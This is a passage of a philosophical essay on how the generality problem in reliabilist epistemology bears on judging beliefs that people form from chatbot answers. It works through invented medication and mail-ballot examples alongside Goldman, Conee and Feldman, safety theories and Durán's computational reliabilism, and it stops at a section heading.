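# The generality problem for judging beliefs induced by AI outputs

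## Why a belief cannot be judged until its method is named

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, many philosophers hold that a belief is well formed if the person reached it in a way that usually leads to truth. But the way a person reached a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and the methods that fit these descriptions go wrong at very different rates. The verdict on the belief therefore depends on which description is used. The generality problem is the problem of choosing that description in a principled way. Philosophers developed it using cases of eyesight and memory, and it also applies to the beliefs that people now take from AI systems.

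A man who has just started taking simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, asks a chatbot whether he can keep drinking grapefruit juice. The chatbot gives a bare answer, telling him to avoid it without offering an argument or a source. He believes the answer, and it is true, because grapefruit raises the level of the drug in the blood. A legitimate influence on his belief is one that respects his ability to reach the truth. The truth of his belief doesn't settle whether the chatbot's influence was legitimate, because a coin toss would have given him the same belief half the time.

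Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, asks how a reader should decide whether to believe a chatbot's output, and argues that the strategies people use with more familiar sources leave them with a new difficulty when the source is a chatbot.

### A two-part test for legitimate influence

One proposal is that an AI's influence on a person's belief is legitimate if the belief is safe or reliably formed, and if the person bases it on reasons that support it. Most of the difficulty is in defining these terms.

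Several recent works come close to this test without quite stating it. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 allows that people may depend on a source they cannot check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but adds that the source must then be "suitably reliable" and the trust "suitably sensitive to this reliability". This is a standard for appropriate trust, which is closely related to legitimate influence. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) borrows a similar pair of conditions from the philosopher Edward Craig's account of the good informant, who must be competent and show some detectable sign by which the inquirer can judge whether to rely on them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses only the reliability condition, and remarks in a footnote that an AI system needs no understanding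 to yield justified outputs so long as it reliably tracks the truth. That remark concerns the system's outputs, but the user's belief has to be judged separately, because someone who believes everything they read on a screen will sometimes happen to be using an excellent chatbot.

There are also rival tests. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, want a standard that people can share without agreeing on which way opinions ought to move. They take theirs from deliberative polls, in which randomly sampled citizens read balanced briefings, argue in small groups and question competing experts before pollsters ask for their views again. In their experiment 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with one of six language models or, in the control group, chatted about travel. The discussions moved average opinion in directions that correlated with the shifts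 in earlier polls on the same proposals, and the travel chats showed no such correlation. It's a useful result, but Hewitt and colleagues themselves warn that matching shifts do not show matching mechanisms: a model may have moved people by quite different means. The two-part test is about exactly those means. (Other writers come at legitimacy from the opposite end, by defining manipulation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding.)

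### Process reliabilism and the maple tree

The idea of a reliably formed belief comes from process reliabilism. Goldman (1979) developed it in *What Is Justified Belief?* after concluding that earlier accounts of justification failed because they ignored what caused the belief. In one of his examples, a man called Nelson believes a complex mathematical truth. The proposition could not be false, but if Nelson reached it by confused reasoning, his belief is still unjustified.

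Goldman compared bad causes of belief (wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation) with good ones (perception, memory, sound reasoning, introspection) and noticed that the bad ones produce error much of the time, while the good ones mostly produce truth. He therefore proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on how reliably the process that caused it produces true beliefs. Justification comes in degrees, so someone who thinks he has seen a mountain goat is better justified after a good look at thirty yards than after a glimpse across a valley. Goldman set no exact threshold and did not require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. The believer need not be able to state a justification, or even know that he has one. Even flawless reasoning can yield falsehoods from false premises, so Goldman required that reasoning mostly give true conclusions when its premises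 are true, and that the person be justified in believing those premises.

Philosophers distinguish a token, a particular event or thing, from a type, a repeatable kind it belongs to. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one letter type, a. The man's coming to believe, at his kitchen table on a certain Tuesday, that he should avoid grapefruit juice is a token. It produced one belief, so its success rate is either 100 per cent or zero, which just restates whether that belief was true. As Goldman pointed out, only types have statistical properties such as yielding truth 80 per cent of the time. So only a repeatable way of forming beliefs can be reliable. Reliabilists call this a process type; "method" is the plainer word. Its reliability is the share of true beliefs among those it produces over a stated range of cases.

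But every token belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, made the standard example of this out of something very ordinary. Smith has good eyesight and knows her trees. One sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a maple close by, and believes that there is a maple near the house. Obviously she is justified. But by what method did she form the belief? All of these are true descriptions of it:

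- forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable;
- judging that a maple is near from a visual experience of characteristically maple-like leaves, which is much more reliable;
- judging the species of a tree that stands behind a solid obstruction, which is mostly hopeless (the obstruction here happens to be a pane of glass).

Conee and Feldman note that the list is endless, because the event has as many types as it has properties. Reliabilism cannot be used to judge Smith's belief until somebody says which type counts.

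Goldman anticipated this difficulty and called it "a critical problem". A method described narrowly enough has only one instance, so an obviously bad belief can count as the product of a perfectly reliable method. He thought that people ordinarily describe methods broadly, but admitted that he could not say by what rule. He tentatively suggested that a method should accept inputs with any content. This would rule out "believe whatever the Pope asserts", which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible but, in Goldman's judgment, still would not make the resulting beliefs justified. It would also rule out "believe whatever this chatbot asserts", one of the first descriptions most people would give of the method in the grapefruit case.

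What would count as solving the problem? Conee and Feldman set three requirements.

A solution must be principled, because otherwise one could choose a description case by case to get the answer one already wanted. They compare this to a theory on which "the suitable type" of horse wins races, where the theorist learns which type was suitable by seeing which horse won. The rule may be vague or vary with context, but it must pick out a method wherever there is a definite fact about whether a belief is justified.

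A solution to the generality problem must also classify cases defensibly, so that the reliability of the methods it picks out roughly matches how justified the beliefs are. Everyday categories do this badly because they can group justified beliefs with unjustified ones. For example, someone might form a belief that there is a tree in the garden, and another about how many leaves it has, both from "a hasty glance", but the glance justifies only the first belief.

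The rule for naming a belief's method also must not rely on a prior judgment of the evidence. If the only two methods were believing on adequate evidence and believing on inadequate evidence, the results would look fine, but they would depend entirely on the judgment about the evidence, and reliability would add nothing.

Each requirement is fairly easy to meet if one gives up another. Conee and Feldman considered everyday categories, scientific categories and appeals to context, concluded that nothing meets all three requirements, and called the prospects for process reliabilism "worse than bleak". Philosophers dispute whether every theory of justification faces some version of the problem.

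After fixing the method, we must also choose the cases over which to count its successes, called the range of evaluation. This choice is easy to confuse with the choice of method. Goldman imagined a world where a benevolent demon makes wishes come true, so the same method, wishful thinking, is reliable there and unreliable here. Conee and Feldman adopt a sensible answer from William Alston, who counts a wide range of situations of the sort people typically encounter. They add that the generality problem arises whatever range one chooses. Both choices are open for the man with the grapefruit juice. "Trusting a chatbot about medicines" and "trusting a chatbot about a well-documented drug interaction" are different methods, and either could have a different success rate over last year's questions than over next year's.

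### Safety and the stopped clock

Perhaps we should ask whether the particular belief could easily have been false, rather than how often its method succeeds. A belief that could not easily have been false is called safe, and safety accounts for something that reliability misses. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, illustrates the difference with a lottery. If you conclude that your ticket has lost merely by reflecting on the odds, your method is about as reliable as a method can be. Yet Pritchard argues that you don't know you lost, because you would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Reading the result in a respected newspaper does give you knowledge, since newspapers take great care over such results. He makes the same point with a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but nearly jams on every jump.

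Philosophers usually explain "could easily have been false" in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things might have gone. A world is close if it differs little from the actual one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the three best-known versions of the condition.

Ernest Sosa's condition is that if the person were to believe the proposition, it would be true. He takes this to mean that it is true in every close world where the person believes it by the method actually used. Pritchard is slightly more lenient, requiring the belief to be true in all the very close worlds where the person forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones. Timothy Williamson's condition is that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He allows no error in any close case, and he also counts more things as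 errors, including false beliefs in other propositions that the same method produces. The common core is that a belief is safe if it is not false in close possible cases where the person forms it by the same method.

The standard example comes from Bertrand Russell. A man looks at a clock that reads noon and believes that it is noon. He is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Although he has a good reason for his belief, nearly everyone agrees that he doesn't know the time. All three versions can explain this, because if he had looked a minute later, he would have formed the same belief and it would have been false.

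That definition of safety needs the words "by the same method" to exclude cases in which the person forms the belief in a different way. Suppose a woman reads noon off a working clock. She nearly left her glasses at home that morning, and without them she would have guessed the time from the light and might well have taken half past eleven for noon. So there is a close case in which she falsely believes that it is noon, and if that case counts, her belief is unsafe. This is the wrong result, because what she might have guessed has no bearing on what she read off the clock.

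With the clause in place, however, we have to say what the method was. Suppose the woman is in a station where the clock on the next platform has stopped. Her belief is unsafe if her method was "reading a station clock", because she could easily have read the stopped one, but it is safe if her method was "reading this clock". Similarly, we could describe the method of Russell's man as "reading this stopped clock at noon". That description is accurate, and the method never yields a false belief, so his belief would count as safe. We need some way to rule this description out, and the definition of safety doesn't provide one.

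So the generality problem remains when we move from reliability to safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point and notes that Williamson acknowledges it. He distinguishes methods very finely, and an example shows why. Suppose you look at a pencil on your desk, then walk slowly backwards until it is a blur. If "looking at the pencil" were one method throughout, the errors you would make from across the room would prevent you from having knowledge close up. For Williamson, the method can therefore change without your noticing. Believing that two people are married because each wears a ring can involve two different methods, if one of them wears the ring reliably and the other does not.

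Williamson gives no independent rule for how finely to distinguish methods. For him, whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. If a process reliabilist said this, Conee and Feldman would object that it assumes the verdict the theory is supposed to deliver. Williamson isn't trying to define knowledge in other terms, so this isn't a fault by his own standards. But it gives little help with the grapefruit case, where the dispute is about whether the man knows.

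The versions also differ over whether to count other beliefs that the same method could have produced. In the encyclopedia's example, Pat draws cards with sentences on them out of a hat and comes to believe both "oranges are fruits" and "America is a province of Australia". The belief about oranges passes on Sosa's version, which looks only at the proposition believed, because it could not easily have been false. It fails on Williamson's broader formulations, because the same method could easily have given Pat a falsehood. The interaction between grapefruit and simvastatin is also a stable fact, so on the narrow version the man's belief is safe even if he formed it by tossing a coin. Anyone who wants to apply safety to chatbots therefore has to count the other beliefs that the method would have produced, and the result then depends heavily on how broadly we describe the method.

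Pritchard's verdict on generative AI depends on how the method is described. He holds that generative AI is reliable but unsafe, since it can easily produce fabrications among its mostly accurate answers, and that a belief based only on "the AI said so" is therefore not knowledge. (He allows that people can gain knowledge with its help if they check its output or have independent support.) His argument works if "the AI said so" is the right description of the method. Under a narrower description, such as relying on a current system for a fact that every pharmacy leaflet repeats, it's far from clear that the method could easily have led to a false belief.

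### Basing and the likelihood ratio

The other half of the test might look like a refuge, since it concerns reasons and mentions neither rates nor close worlds.

Basing is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. Suppose a juror has studied bank records that prove the fraud, but believes the defendant is guilty because she dislikes his face. She has good reasons for her belief, but it is not based on them. Goldman describes the general case: someone justifiably believes one thing, which entails another, but believes the second for an unrelated reason. The first belief then does not make the second justified. Basing therefore depends on the reasons that moved the person to believe, not on the reasons available on the page or screen.

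Whether evidence supports a belief depends partly on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the belief by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a chatbot says "avoid" for 95 of every 100 risky combinations of food and drug and for 5 of every 100 harmless ones. The ratio is 19, so a man who began at even odds that his combination was risky should end up 95 per cent confident that it is. If an overcautious chatbot says "avoid" for 95 of every 100 risky combinations and 90 of every 100 harmless ones, the ratio is about 1.06. He should then end up only 51 per cent confident, so the warning gives him almost no evidence, even when it's right.

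Being persuaded can itself be a sign in this sense. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) examines whether AI persuasion favours true claims over false ones even when the model is allowed to lie and invent evidence. If it does, the fact that a model persuaded someone is some evidence for the claim, but if it favours neither, the ratio is 1 and the fact is no evidence.

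But a likelihood ratio also depends on how the sign is described. "The chatbot said avoid" has one ratio. "The chatbot said avoid, about one of the most commonly prescribed drugs" may have a much higher one, and "something on my phone sounded sure of itself" may have one close to 1. The man at the kitchen table encountered all three signs at once. Which of them supports his belief depends on which he was responding to, and we can't settle that without saying a good deal about his method.

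## One chatbot answer judged under six descriptions of the method

Maya, a fictitious voter, has a mail ballot to send in October 2026. She asks an AI assistant whether her state counts mail ballots postmarked by election day. In one confident paragraph, the assistant says yes and quotes a rule that counties must count a ballot postmarked by election day if it arrives within a week. It then infers that a ballot postmarked 3 November will count even if it arrives on the 6th. Maya believes the answer, and it is true.

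The question is reasonable to ask because general knowledge won't settle it. According to the Movement Advancement Project's *Mail Ballot Receipt Deadlines*, 14 states and the District of Columbia accept ballots that arrive after election day if they were postmarked in time, 31 states require them by election day, and five require them earlier. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Mail Ballot Deadlines, 2014-2024* (2026) shows that 20 of 56 states and territories changed their deadlines at least once in that decade. Kansas accepted ballots up to three days late in 2024 but set its 2026 deadline at election day. Until June 2026, it was uncertain whether states could keep accepting late ballots. The Supreme Court then rejected a Republican challenge to Mississippi's law and ruled that they could, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court says states can count mail ballots that arrive after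 Election Day* (2026).

Suppose that Maya formed her belief well if at least 90 per cent of the beliefs her method produces are true. The table describes her method in six ways and shows how many of the beliefs formed by each method so described are true. All the numbers are invented.

| Description of the method | True beliefs | Rate | Verdict at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing this assistant on any question | 9,300 of 10,000 | 93% | Pass |
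| Believing this assistant on voting rules | 140 of 200 | 70% | Fail |
| Believing this assistant on this question, in small rewordings | 48 of 50 | 96% | Pass |
| Believing fluent, confident text on rules, from any source | 300 of 500 | 60% | Fail |
| Believing the conclusions of arguments she finds convincing | 400 of 500 | 80% | Fail |
| Accepting conclusions after checking the quoted rule | 98 of 100 | 98% | Pass |

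Three descriptions pass and three fail, although Maya, the assistant and the answer are the same throughout.

Using the assistant's rates for Maya assumes that she would believe whatever it told her. If she would have spotted some of its mistakes, her own record would be better than the assistant's. But to reach 90 per cent on voting rules, she would need to reject at least 45 of the 60 wrong answers while accepting all 140 right ones.

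### Narrowing the description flips the verdict twice

The first three rows use nested sets of cases. The 50 rewordings of Maya's question are among the 200 questions about voting rules, which are among the 10,000 questions of every kind. Her belief passes under the broadest description, fails when we narrow the description to voting rules, and passes again when we narrow it to her own question.

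Voting rules make up 2 per cent of the questions but account for 60 of the assistant's 700 errors, or nearly 9 per cent. They are too small a share of the questions for these errors to pull the overall rate below the pass mark. Maya happens to have asked a voting question that the assistant handles well, and her question and its rewordings produce only two of the 60 errors. On the other 150 voting questions, the assistant is right 92 times, or 61 per cent. This unevenness is realistic, as *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* describes the failures of these systems as uneven and dependent on context.

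The flips don't depend much on the choice of 90 per cent either, since any pass mark above 70 and up to 93 per cent produces both.

Anyone who favours narrow descriptions because more detail is better has to say where to stop. Otherwise, detail can be added until the method is believing this assistant on this question, in exactly these words, on this occasion, which is the single-instance method Goldman warned about.

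Sorting beliefs by how general they are doesn't solve the problem either. Conee and Feldman considered the idea that equally general beliefs come from the same method, and rejected it. "This is a giraffe" and "this is a crocodile" both classify an animal by species, but most people can recognise a nearby giraffe, while many would mistake a crocodile for an alligator. Maya's case is similar. "My state counts ballots postmarked by election day" is about as general as "my state lets people register on election day", but the assistant might be very reliable on one and very unreliable on the other.

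The remaining descriptions are neither broader nor narrower than the ones that name the assistant, because they pick out what Maya responded to and let the source vary. A well-written leaflet about parking permits is fluent text on rules, but no assistant wrote it. The assistant's answer to a chemistry question is among the 10,000, but it isn't about rules. So we have to decide what the description should be about as well as how broad it should be.

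### Two errors in fifty, and whether the belief is safe

The rewordings matter for safety as well as reliability because Maya could easily have used one of them. She might have typed "absentee" instead of "mail", or put the question the other way round. In two of the 50 versions, the assistant answers no and she believes it, which raises the question of whether her actual belief is safe.

We first have to decide whether those two errors count against the safety of her belief. The law is the same however she phrases her question, so in the two bad cases she falsely believes the opposite of what she now believes. On Ernest Sosa's version of safety, which concerns only the proposition the person actually believes, the two errors are irrelevant and her belief is safe. Pritchard (2012), in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, counts such errors because the same method could easily have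 led the person to a falsehood.

If the errors do count, Pritchard and Timothy Williamson can give different verdicts, because Pritchard tolerates a few errors outside the very closest cases and Williamson tolerates none. Pritchard bases his tolerance on how we judge luck. We consider a man luckier if a sniper's bullet misses him by inches than if it misses him by several feet. Pritchard's verdict therefore depends on how close the two errors are, as well as on how many there are.

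Suppose that both errors come from long, rambling versions in which Maya asks about her ballot in the middle of a story about moving house. She could have written that, but it is quite different from the single line she typed. Her belief can then pass Pritchard's test, because it would be true in all the closest cases and in nearly all the others. Now suppose instead that the success rate is still 96 per cent, but the wording made no difference and the assistant erred twice because such systems usually choose their words partly at random. Then she could have got a false answer by asking in exactly the same way. This is much more like Pritchard's lottery, and he would presumably call her belief unsafe.

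If all 50 rewordings are close cases of the same method, Williamson's view allows no errors among them, so the two errors mean that Maya doesn't know that her state will count her ballot. The high success rate doesn't help, because safety depends on what happens in close possible cases, however improbable they are. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, describes it as "modal, not probabilistic". Because he distinguishes methods very finely, he could still avoid the verdict by saying that a rambling question gives Maya a different basis for her belief than a short one does. But that would replace the description in the table with a narrower one.

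*Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) disputes Pritchard's view that closeness matters more than probability. It argues that appealing to possible worlds has no advantage over the view that knowledge depends on how probable the evidence makes a belief. If that is right, it should matter a good deal that the assistant gets this question right 48 times in 50, and where the two errors fall should matter less.

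Somebody also has to decide what counts as a small rewording. "Does my state count ballots mailed by election day?" is a different question from Maya's, though the wording is similar. VoteAmerica's *Absentee and mail ballot deadlines* warns that the Postal Service does not guarantee a postmark on the day a voter drops off a ballot. A ballot mailed on election day could therefore get a late postmark, so an unqualified yes would be wrong. If the 50 versions included a few questions like this, the assistant's score would fall even if it handled Maya's question just as well.

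The Supreme Court could also have ruled the other way in June. An assistant whose training text predated the ruling might still have said yes in October, and the belief Maya actually holds would then have been false. That would be an error even on Sosa's version if the case is close enough, which is hard to say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a close world need not share the whole history of the actual one, but also that we shouldn't expect a precise account of which worlds are close.

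### The check that Maya may not have made

The last description in the table has the best success rate because it includes a check that an invented rule would almost always fail. Maya could, for example, compare the assistant's quotation with the statute on her state's election site. If the 100 conclusions all began as answers about voting rules, 70 per cent of which are true, the odds that each answer was true were 7 to 3 before the check. A success rate of 98 per cent means odds of 49 to 1 after it, so passing the check must have a likelihood ratio of 21. The two remaining errors might come from rules that the assistant quoted correctly but misapplied.

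None of this helps Maya if she read the paragraph and closed the app. She could have checked the rule, and it would have passed, but in that case checking didn't help produce her belief.

Goldman distinguishes two uses of "justified". The *ex post* use applies to a belief someone actually holds, and the *ex ante* use applies to what a person would be justified in believing, whether or not they believe it. Suppose Maya read the official voter guide last week and could recall its section on postmarks if she tried. She is then justified *ex ante* in believing that her ballot will count. But if she never thinks of the guide and just takes the assistant's word, the guide does not help justify her actual belief. The statute, which she has not read, does not justify her even *ex ante*, because that use covers only what she could work out from her present state of mind, and looking up a law would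 add new evidence.

Goldman also thinks a belief can be unjustified because the person ignored a good method that would have led them to give it up. His example is Jones, who keeps trusting his memories of being seven after his parents tell him, falsely but very credibly, that those memories are fake. But Goldman has in mind people who fail to use evidence they already have, and he doesn't require them to collect more. On this view, Maya would be at fault if she remembered the assistant giving her two wrong polling places last month and ignored it, but not merely for leaving the statute unread. Reading it would only have confirmed her belief.

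The timing of a check matters less than whether it supports the belief. Goldman counts both what started a belief and what sustains it among its causes. If Maya believed the answer at once, but looked up the rule the next morning and has relied on what she found ever since, the 98 per cent description applies to her from that morning on.

### Three questions about Maya's belief

People who disagree about whether Maya's belief is well formed may be disagreeing about any of three things.

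Which descriptions are true of Maya is a question of fact, and much of it is psychological. It depends on whether she checked the rule, and on whether the inference in the paragraph helped to convince her or she would have been just as sure if the assistant had only said yes. Experiments can show what people usually rely on when they read such answers. But even given a complete account of her thinking, several descriptions would probably still be true. Conee and Feldman compare forming a belief with boiling a pot of water at sea level. This is boiling water at sea-level pressure, boiling water and boiling a liquid, and none of these is more real than the others. Similarly, when Maya believed this assistant about a postmark rule, she also believed it about voting and about something.

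More facts about Maya can't settle which description counts, because all the remaining descriptions are accurate. "Believing this assistant on any question" and "believing it on voting rules" both describe what she did, but they lead to opposite verdicts. To choose between them, we need a principle of the kind that Conee and Feldman require. Without one, a critic who finds Maya gullible will pick the 70 per cent figure and a friend will pick the 96 per cent figure, both without giving a reason.

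Even when everyone agrees on the description of the method, they can disagree about which cases to count when measuring its reliability. Suppose the method is "believing this assistant about postmark deadlines", and the assistant is a crude one that tells every voter yes. If we count one question from each state and one from the District of Columbia, it is right in 15 of 51 cases (29 per cent), according to the Movement Advancement Project's figures. If we count only the questions Maya is likely to ask, which are about her own state, it is right every time. William Alston proposes counting the situations we typically encounter, but this leaves open whether "we" means American voters or Maya.

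A similar choice is whether reliability means a method's actual long-run success rate or its propensity to succeed, which includes cases that never arise. Goldman left this open. *Beyond transparency* (2025), which applies process reliabilism to algorithms, favors the propensity reading, on which an algorithm is reliable if it would usually give true outputs, whatever its record so far. An assistant's record and its propensity to succeed can easily differ when it answers questions about changing laws. One that told Kansans in 2024 that the state counted ballots postmarked by election day was right every time, but it was wrong if it still said so in 2026.

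## The view that the method is trusting the AI system

On the simplest view of which description matters, Maya's method is believing the assistant, and her belief that her ballot will count is as well formed as the assistant is reliable. This view accepts the ordinary explanation of her belief. A friend asked why Maya thinks her ballot will count would probably say that the AI told her so, without mentioning postmarks, the wording of her question or the tone of the paragraph.

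Several considerations support this view. We already treat other machines this way. Magnus believes an online shop when its website lists a product as out of stock, and he would repeat this to anyone who asked, although he knows such sites are sometimes wrong. The broad description also matches what users can distinguish. Maya can't see which of the assistant's answers fall in areas it handles badly, so she treats them all alike, and a narrower description would give her credit for a difference she never noticed. Finally, someone can measure a whole system's accuracy rate and publish it before she asks her question, which is hardly possible for fifty rewordings of that question.

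A defender of the broad view also doesn't have to describe the method in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* reports a later argument by Goldman about Henry, who watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots. Henry can't say exactly how she grips the ball or picks her angle, but he can tell that she has some fairly reliable way of scoring. Similarly, a person who has watched an assistant answer well for months may call it reliable without knowing how it works. The comparison favours the assistant a little, because Geraldine shoots in roughly the same way every time, while people ask an assistant about subjects as different as simvastatin and postmarks.

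### How people name a way of forming beliefs

Conee and Feldman doubted that ordinary thought could pick out the method behind a belief. Olsson (2016) reconstructs their reasoning in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*. People agree on a description of the method only if one stands out in the conversation, a description stands out only if somebody has put it into words, and usually nobody has. If so, we would expect people to agree that Smith is justified in believing there is a maple near the house, but to disagree widely about whether she formed the belief reliably.

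Olsson proposed an experiment to test this. Two groups watch the same short films of people forming beliefs. One group says whether each person is justified, and the other says whether each person formed the belief in a reliable way. The groups are separate so that one answer doesn't influence the other. He predicted that people would agree within each group and that the two sets of answers would match.

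Olsson's prediction rests on work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who studied in the 1970s how people name things. People shown a chair tend to call it a chair rather than a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. In one of her studies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between 530 and 533 of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for an object. The usual explanation is that middle-level words give the most information for the least detail. "Furniture" implies almost nothing about a thing's features, "chair" implies legs, a seat and a back, and "kitchen chair" adds little more. Olsson expected people to favor "seeing" over "perceiving" and "seeing clearly" in the same way.

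His colleague Martin Jönsson reported three experiments along these lines in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). In two of them, participants watched clips of characters reaching conclusions and said in their own words how the characters had got there. The participants converged on the same verbs, and Olsson reports that for some clips the agreement was 100 per cent. In the third, people's judgments of how reliable these methods are correlated very strongly with their judgments of whether the resulting beliefs are justified or amount to knowledge. Jönsson also made sure that the order of the examples couldn't explain the results.

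The convergence is better established than the explanation for it. A follow-up paper, *Linguistic Convergence in Verbs for Belief-forming Processes*, again found that people converged on verbs, but the verbs didn't form a neat hierarchy like the one for furniture. Jönsson concluded that the findings partly support Olsson's proposal but cast doubt on the strategy behind explanations like Rosch's.

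Applying these results to Maya takes a further step, because the participants were describing everyday scenes, with verbs such as "seeing", "hearing" and "speculating". People might well say that Maya "asked an AI", but they might also say that she "looked it up", which would put her assistant in the same category as an encyclopedia. Even if people agree on a verb, it may not be the right one. The correlation is between what people think is reliable and what they think is justified, so if most people overrate AI assistants, they will wrongly agree that Maya's belief is justified. Olsson accepts that his account is descriptive and doesn't tell us which description we ought to use.

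Goldman raised a harder problem in correspondence with Olsson. Suppose John sees Susan across a room, with something partly blocking his view. Seeing is reliable, but seeing a partly hidden object is not. Yet if the obstacle hides Susan's body but not her face, his method looks reliable again. Olsson's answer is to take the narrowest category anyone has proposed, note whether it is reliable, and then choose the broadest category with the same verdict. So if John can see Susan's face, his method is simply seeing.

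In Maya's case, the categories under consideration are believing the assistant on any question (93 per cent), on voting rules (70 per cent) and on her own question in small rewordings (96 per cent). The narrowest passes the 90 per cent mark, and the broadest that also passes is believing the assistant on any question, so the rule gives the answer her friend would give. But the narrowest category determines whether her belief passes, and the broadest only determines what the method is called. If nobody had mentioned her particular question, the narrowest category would have been voting rules, and the same belief would have failed.

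### What makes a system reliable

People ordinarily say they trust an AI system without saying what would make it reliable. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, answers this with a theory called computational reliabilism. It starts from the fact that no human can examine every relevant step of a large computation. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called this epistemic opacity. If we can't justify an output by inspecting how the computer reached it, we can still justify it by showing that it came from a reliable process. Durán's "process" includes both the code and the setting in which people design, use and maintain the algorithm.

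He groups the signs of a reliable algorithm, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types:

- technical performance, such as a low error rate in testing and tolerance of new kinds of input;
- scientific practice, meaning how well the developers have built the relevant concepts and theories into the algorithm;
- social scrutiny, such as clinical trials, replication and debate among the people who have to accept or reject its outputs.

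A good test score alone isn't enough. Durán's example is a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy. Its developers had built no theory of crime into it, and he thinks they relied on the wrong indicator. To judge Maya's assistant, one would want to know its score on voting questions, whether it consults current law, and whether election officials have checked its answers.

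Humphreys objected that a single egregious error could make an algorithm unreliable even if it barely changed the success rate. Durán illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into a flight. Its engineers had reused guidance software that worked well on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the software to store. Nobody would go on calling that software reliable, even though one failure after so many successes is statistically insignificant.

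Durán's reply to the objection depends on what caused the error. If it might be a random fault, we should run the algorithm again under similar conditions. An identical error suggests a systematic flaw, but one that doesn't recur may be bad luck, which wouldn't count against the algorithm. If conditions have changed, as when people began wearing surgical masks in front of face-recognition cameras, we should suspend our trust until the old conditions return or somebody adapts the system. If we were relying on a bad indicator and a better one is available, we should switch. If we had overlooked something, we need other people to catch it. For example, NarxCare, a system that flags possible drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán thinks that doctors should have checked her history and that such scrutiny can sometimes override the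 other indicators. He admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case, but argues that revoking trust after any single serious error requires more certainty than any theory can provide.

The advice to run the algorithm again works poorly for AI assistants that choose their words partly at random. Suppose an assistant gives Maya's exact question a wrong answer one time in 25, independently each time. After a wrong answer, a second run would be right 24 times in 25, which would make the error look like bad luck. But about one in 25 voters who asked the question would still get a wrong answer. The randomness is part of how the system normally works, so the errors it causes belong in the error rate.

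Durán's other replies also make it harder to defend the broad description of the method as "believing the system". If we trust a face-recognition system only on uncovered faces, our method is narrower than that. The same goes for NarxCare, which Durán describes as reliable for all other cases but not for this patient.

Humphreys's point about severity is separate from the choice of method. A truth rate counts all errors equally, but a voter who is wrongly told that a late ballot will count may lose her vote, while one who is wrongly told that it won't may only make an unnecessary trip to a drop box. We could allow for this by requiring a higher truth rate where errors do more harm, so the threshold for believing an assistant would vary with the question.

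### Why a bare answer seems to have a broad method

Durán also discusses the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who asks which cases we should use to measure how often a method succeeds. He gives the most careful defence of describing the method broadly for AI outputs, although he ends up not using the system's overall success rate.

Buijsman first considers a system that gives only an answer. A computer tells a user that a picture contains a dog, and she can't see the picture. She may know that the system was accurate in testing, perhaps on more than 90 per cent of the test pictures. But those pictures are a small sample of the possible inputs, and Buijsman argues that virtually every such system is unreliable over all possible inputs. Many possible images are meaningless static, which image classifiers usually had no way to reject. Slight changes to a picture of a yellow bus made one classifier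 label it an ostrich. When researchers rotated images of vehicles in 2019, a classifier got 97 per cent of the possible poses wrong and labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough.

These figures are for image classifiers from around 2018 to 2021, so they provide little evidence of how well a system of late 2026 would recognise an overturned bus. But Buijsman's argument requires only that systems be accurate on some inputs and poor on others.

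He then claims that people can plainly get justified beliefs from such a system when they use it on the kinds of picture it handles well. This would be impossible if the method were "believing this system" and we counted every possible input, because the method would then be unreliable. So we must either describe the method more narrowly or count fewer cases.

Buijsman rejects a narrower description of her method, such as believing this system about clear photographs of dogs, because the main accounts of what a method is don't allow it. Juan Comesaña identifies a method by the evidence on which the person bases the belief, which here is always the AI's output. Olsson and Jönsson go by how people ordinarily describe the case, and Buijsman expects that description to be much the same. Jack Lyons looks at the mental procedure and the factors that alter how it runs, but these are the same for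 the user whether the picture is easy or hard. Only James Beebe's account allows a narrower description, because it divides methods by anything that affects how often they yield true beliefs. Buijsman thinks it divides them so finely that each method yields only true beliefs or only false ones.

This argument is strong for someone who would believe anything on the screen, but weaker for users who react differently to different answers. Someone who has learned to distrust assistants on recent law, and who pauses when the topic comes up, isn't following the same mental procedure for every answer. Maya's assistant also quoted a rule and drew an inference from it, so she received more than a bare answer.

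Nonsense inputs matter less for chatbots than for picture classifiers, because random characters typed into a chatbot will seldom produce a claim that anyone would believe. Maya's assistant also differs from the dog classifier in where it is reliable. It is reliable over all 10,000 questions but unreliable on voting rules, whereas the classifier is unreliable over all possible pictures but reliable on ordinary ones. In both cases, the overall rate is a poor guide to the reliability of the answer in front of the user.

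### Counting only similar cases

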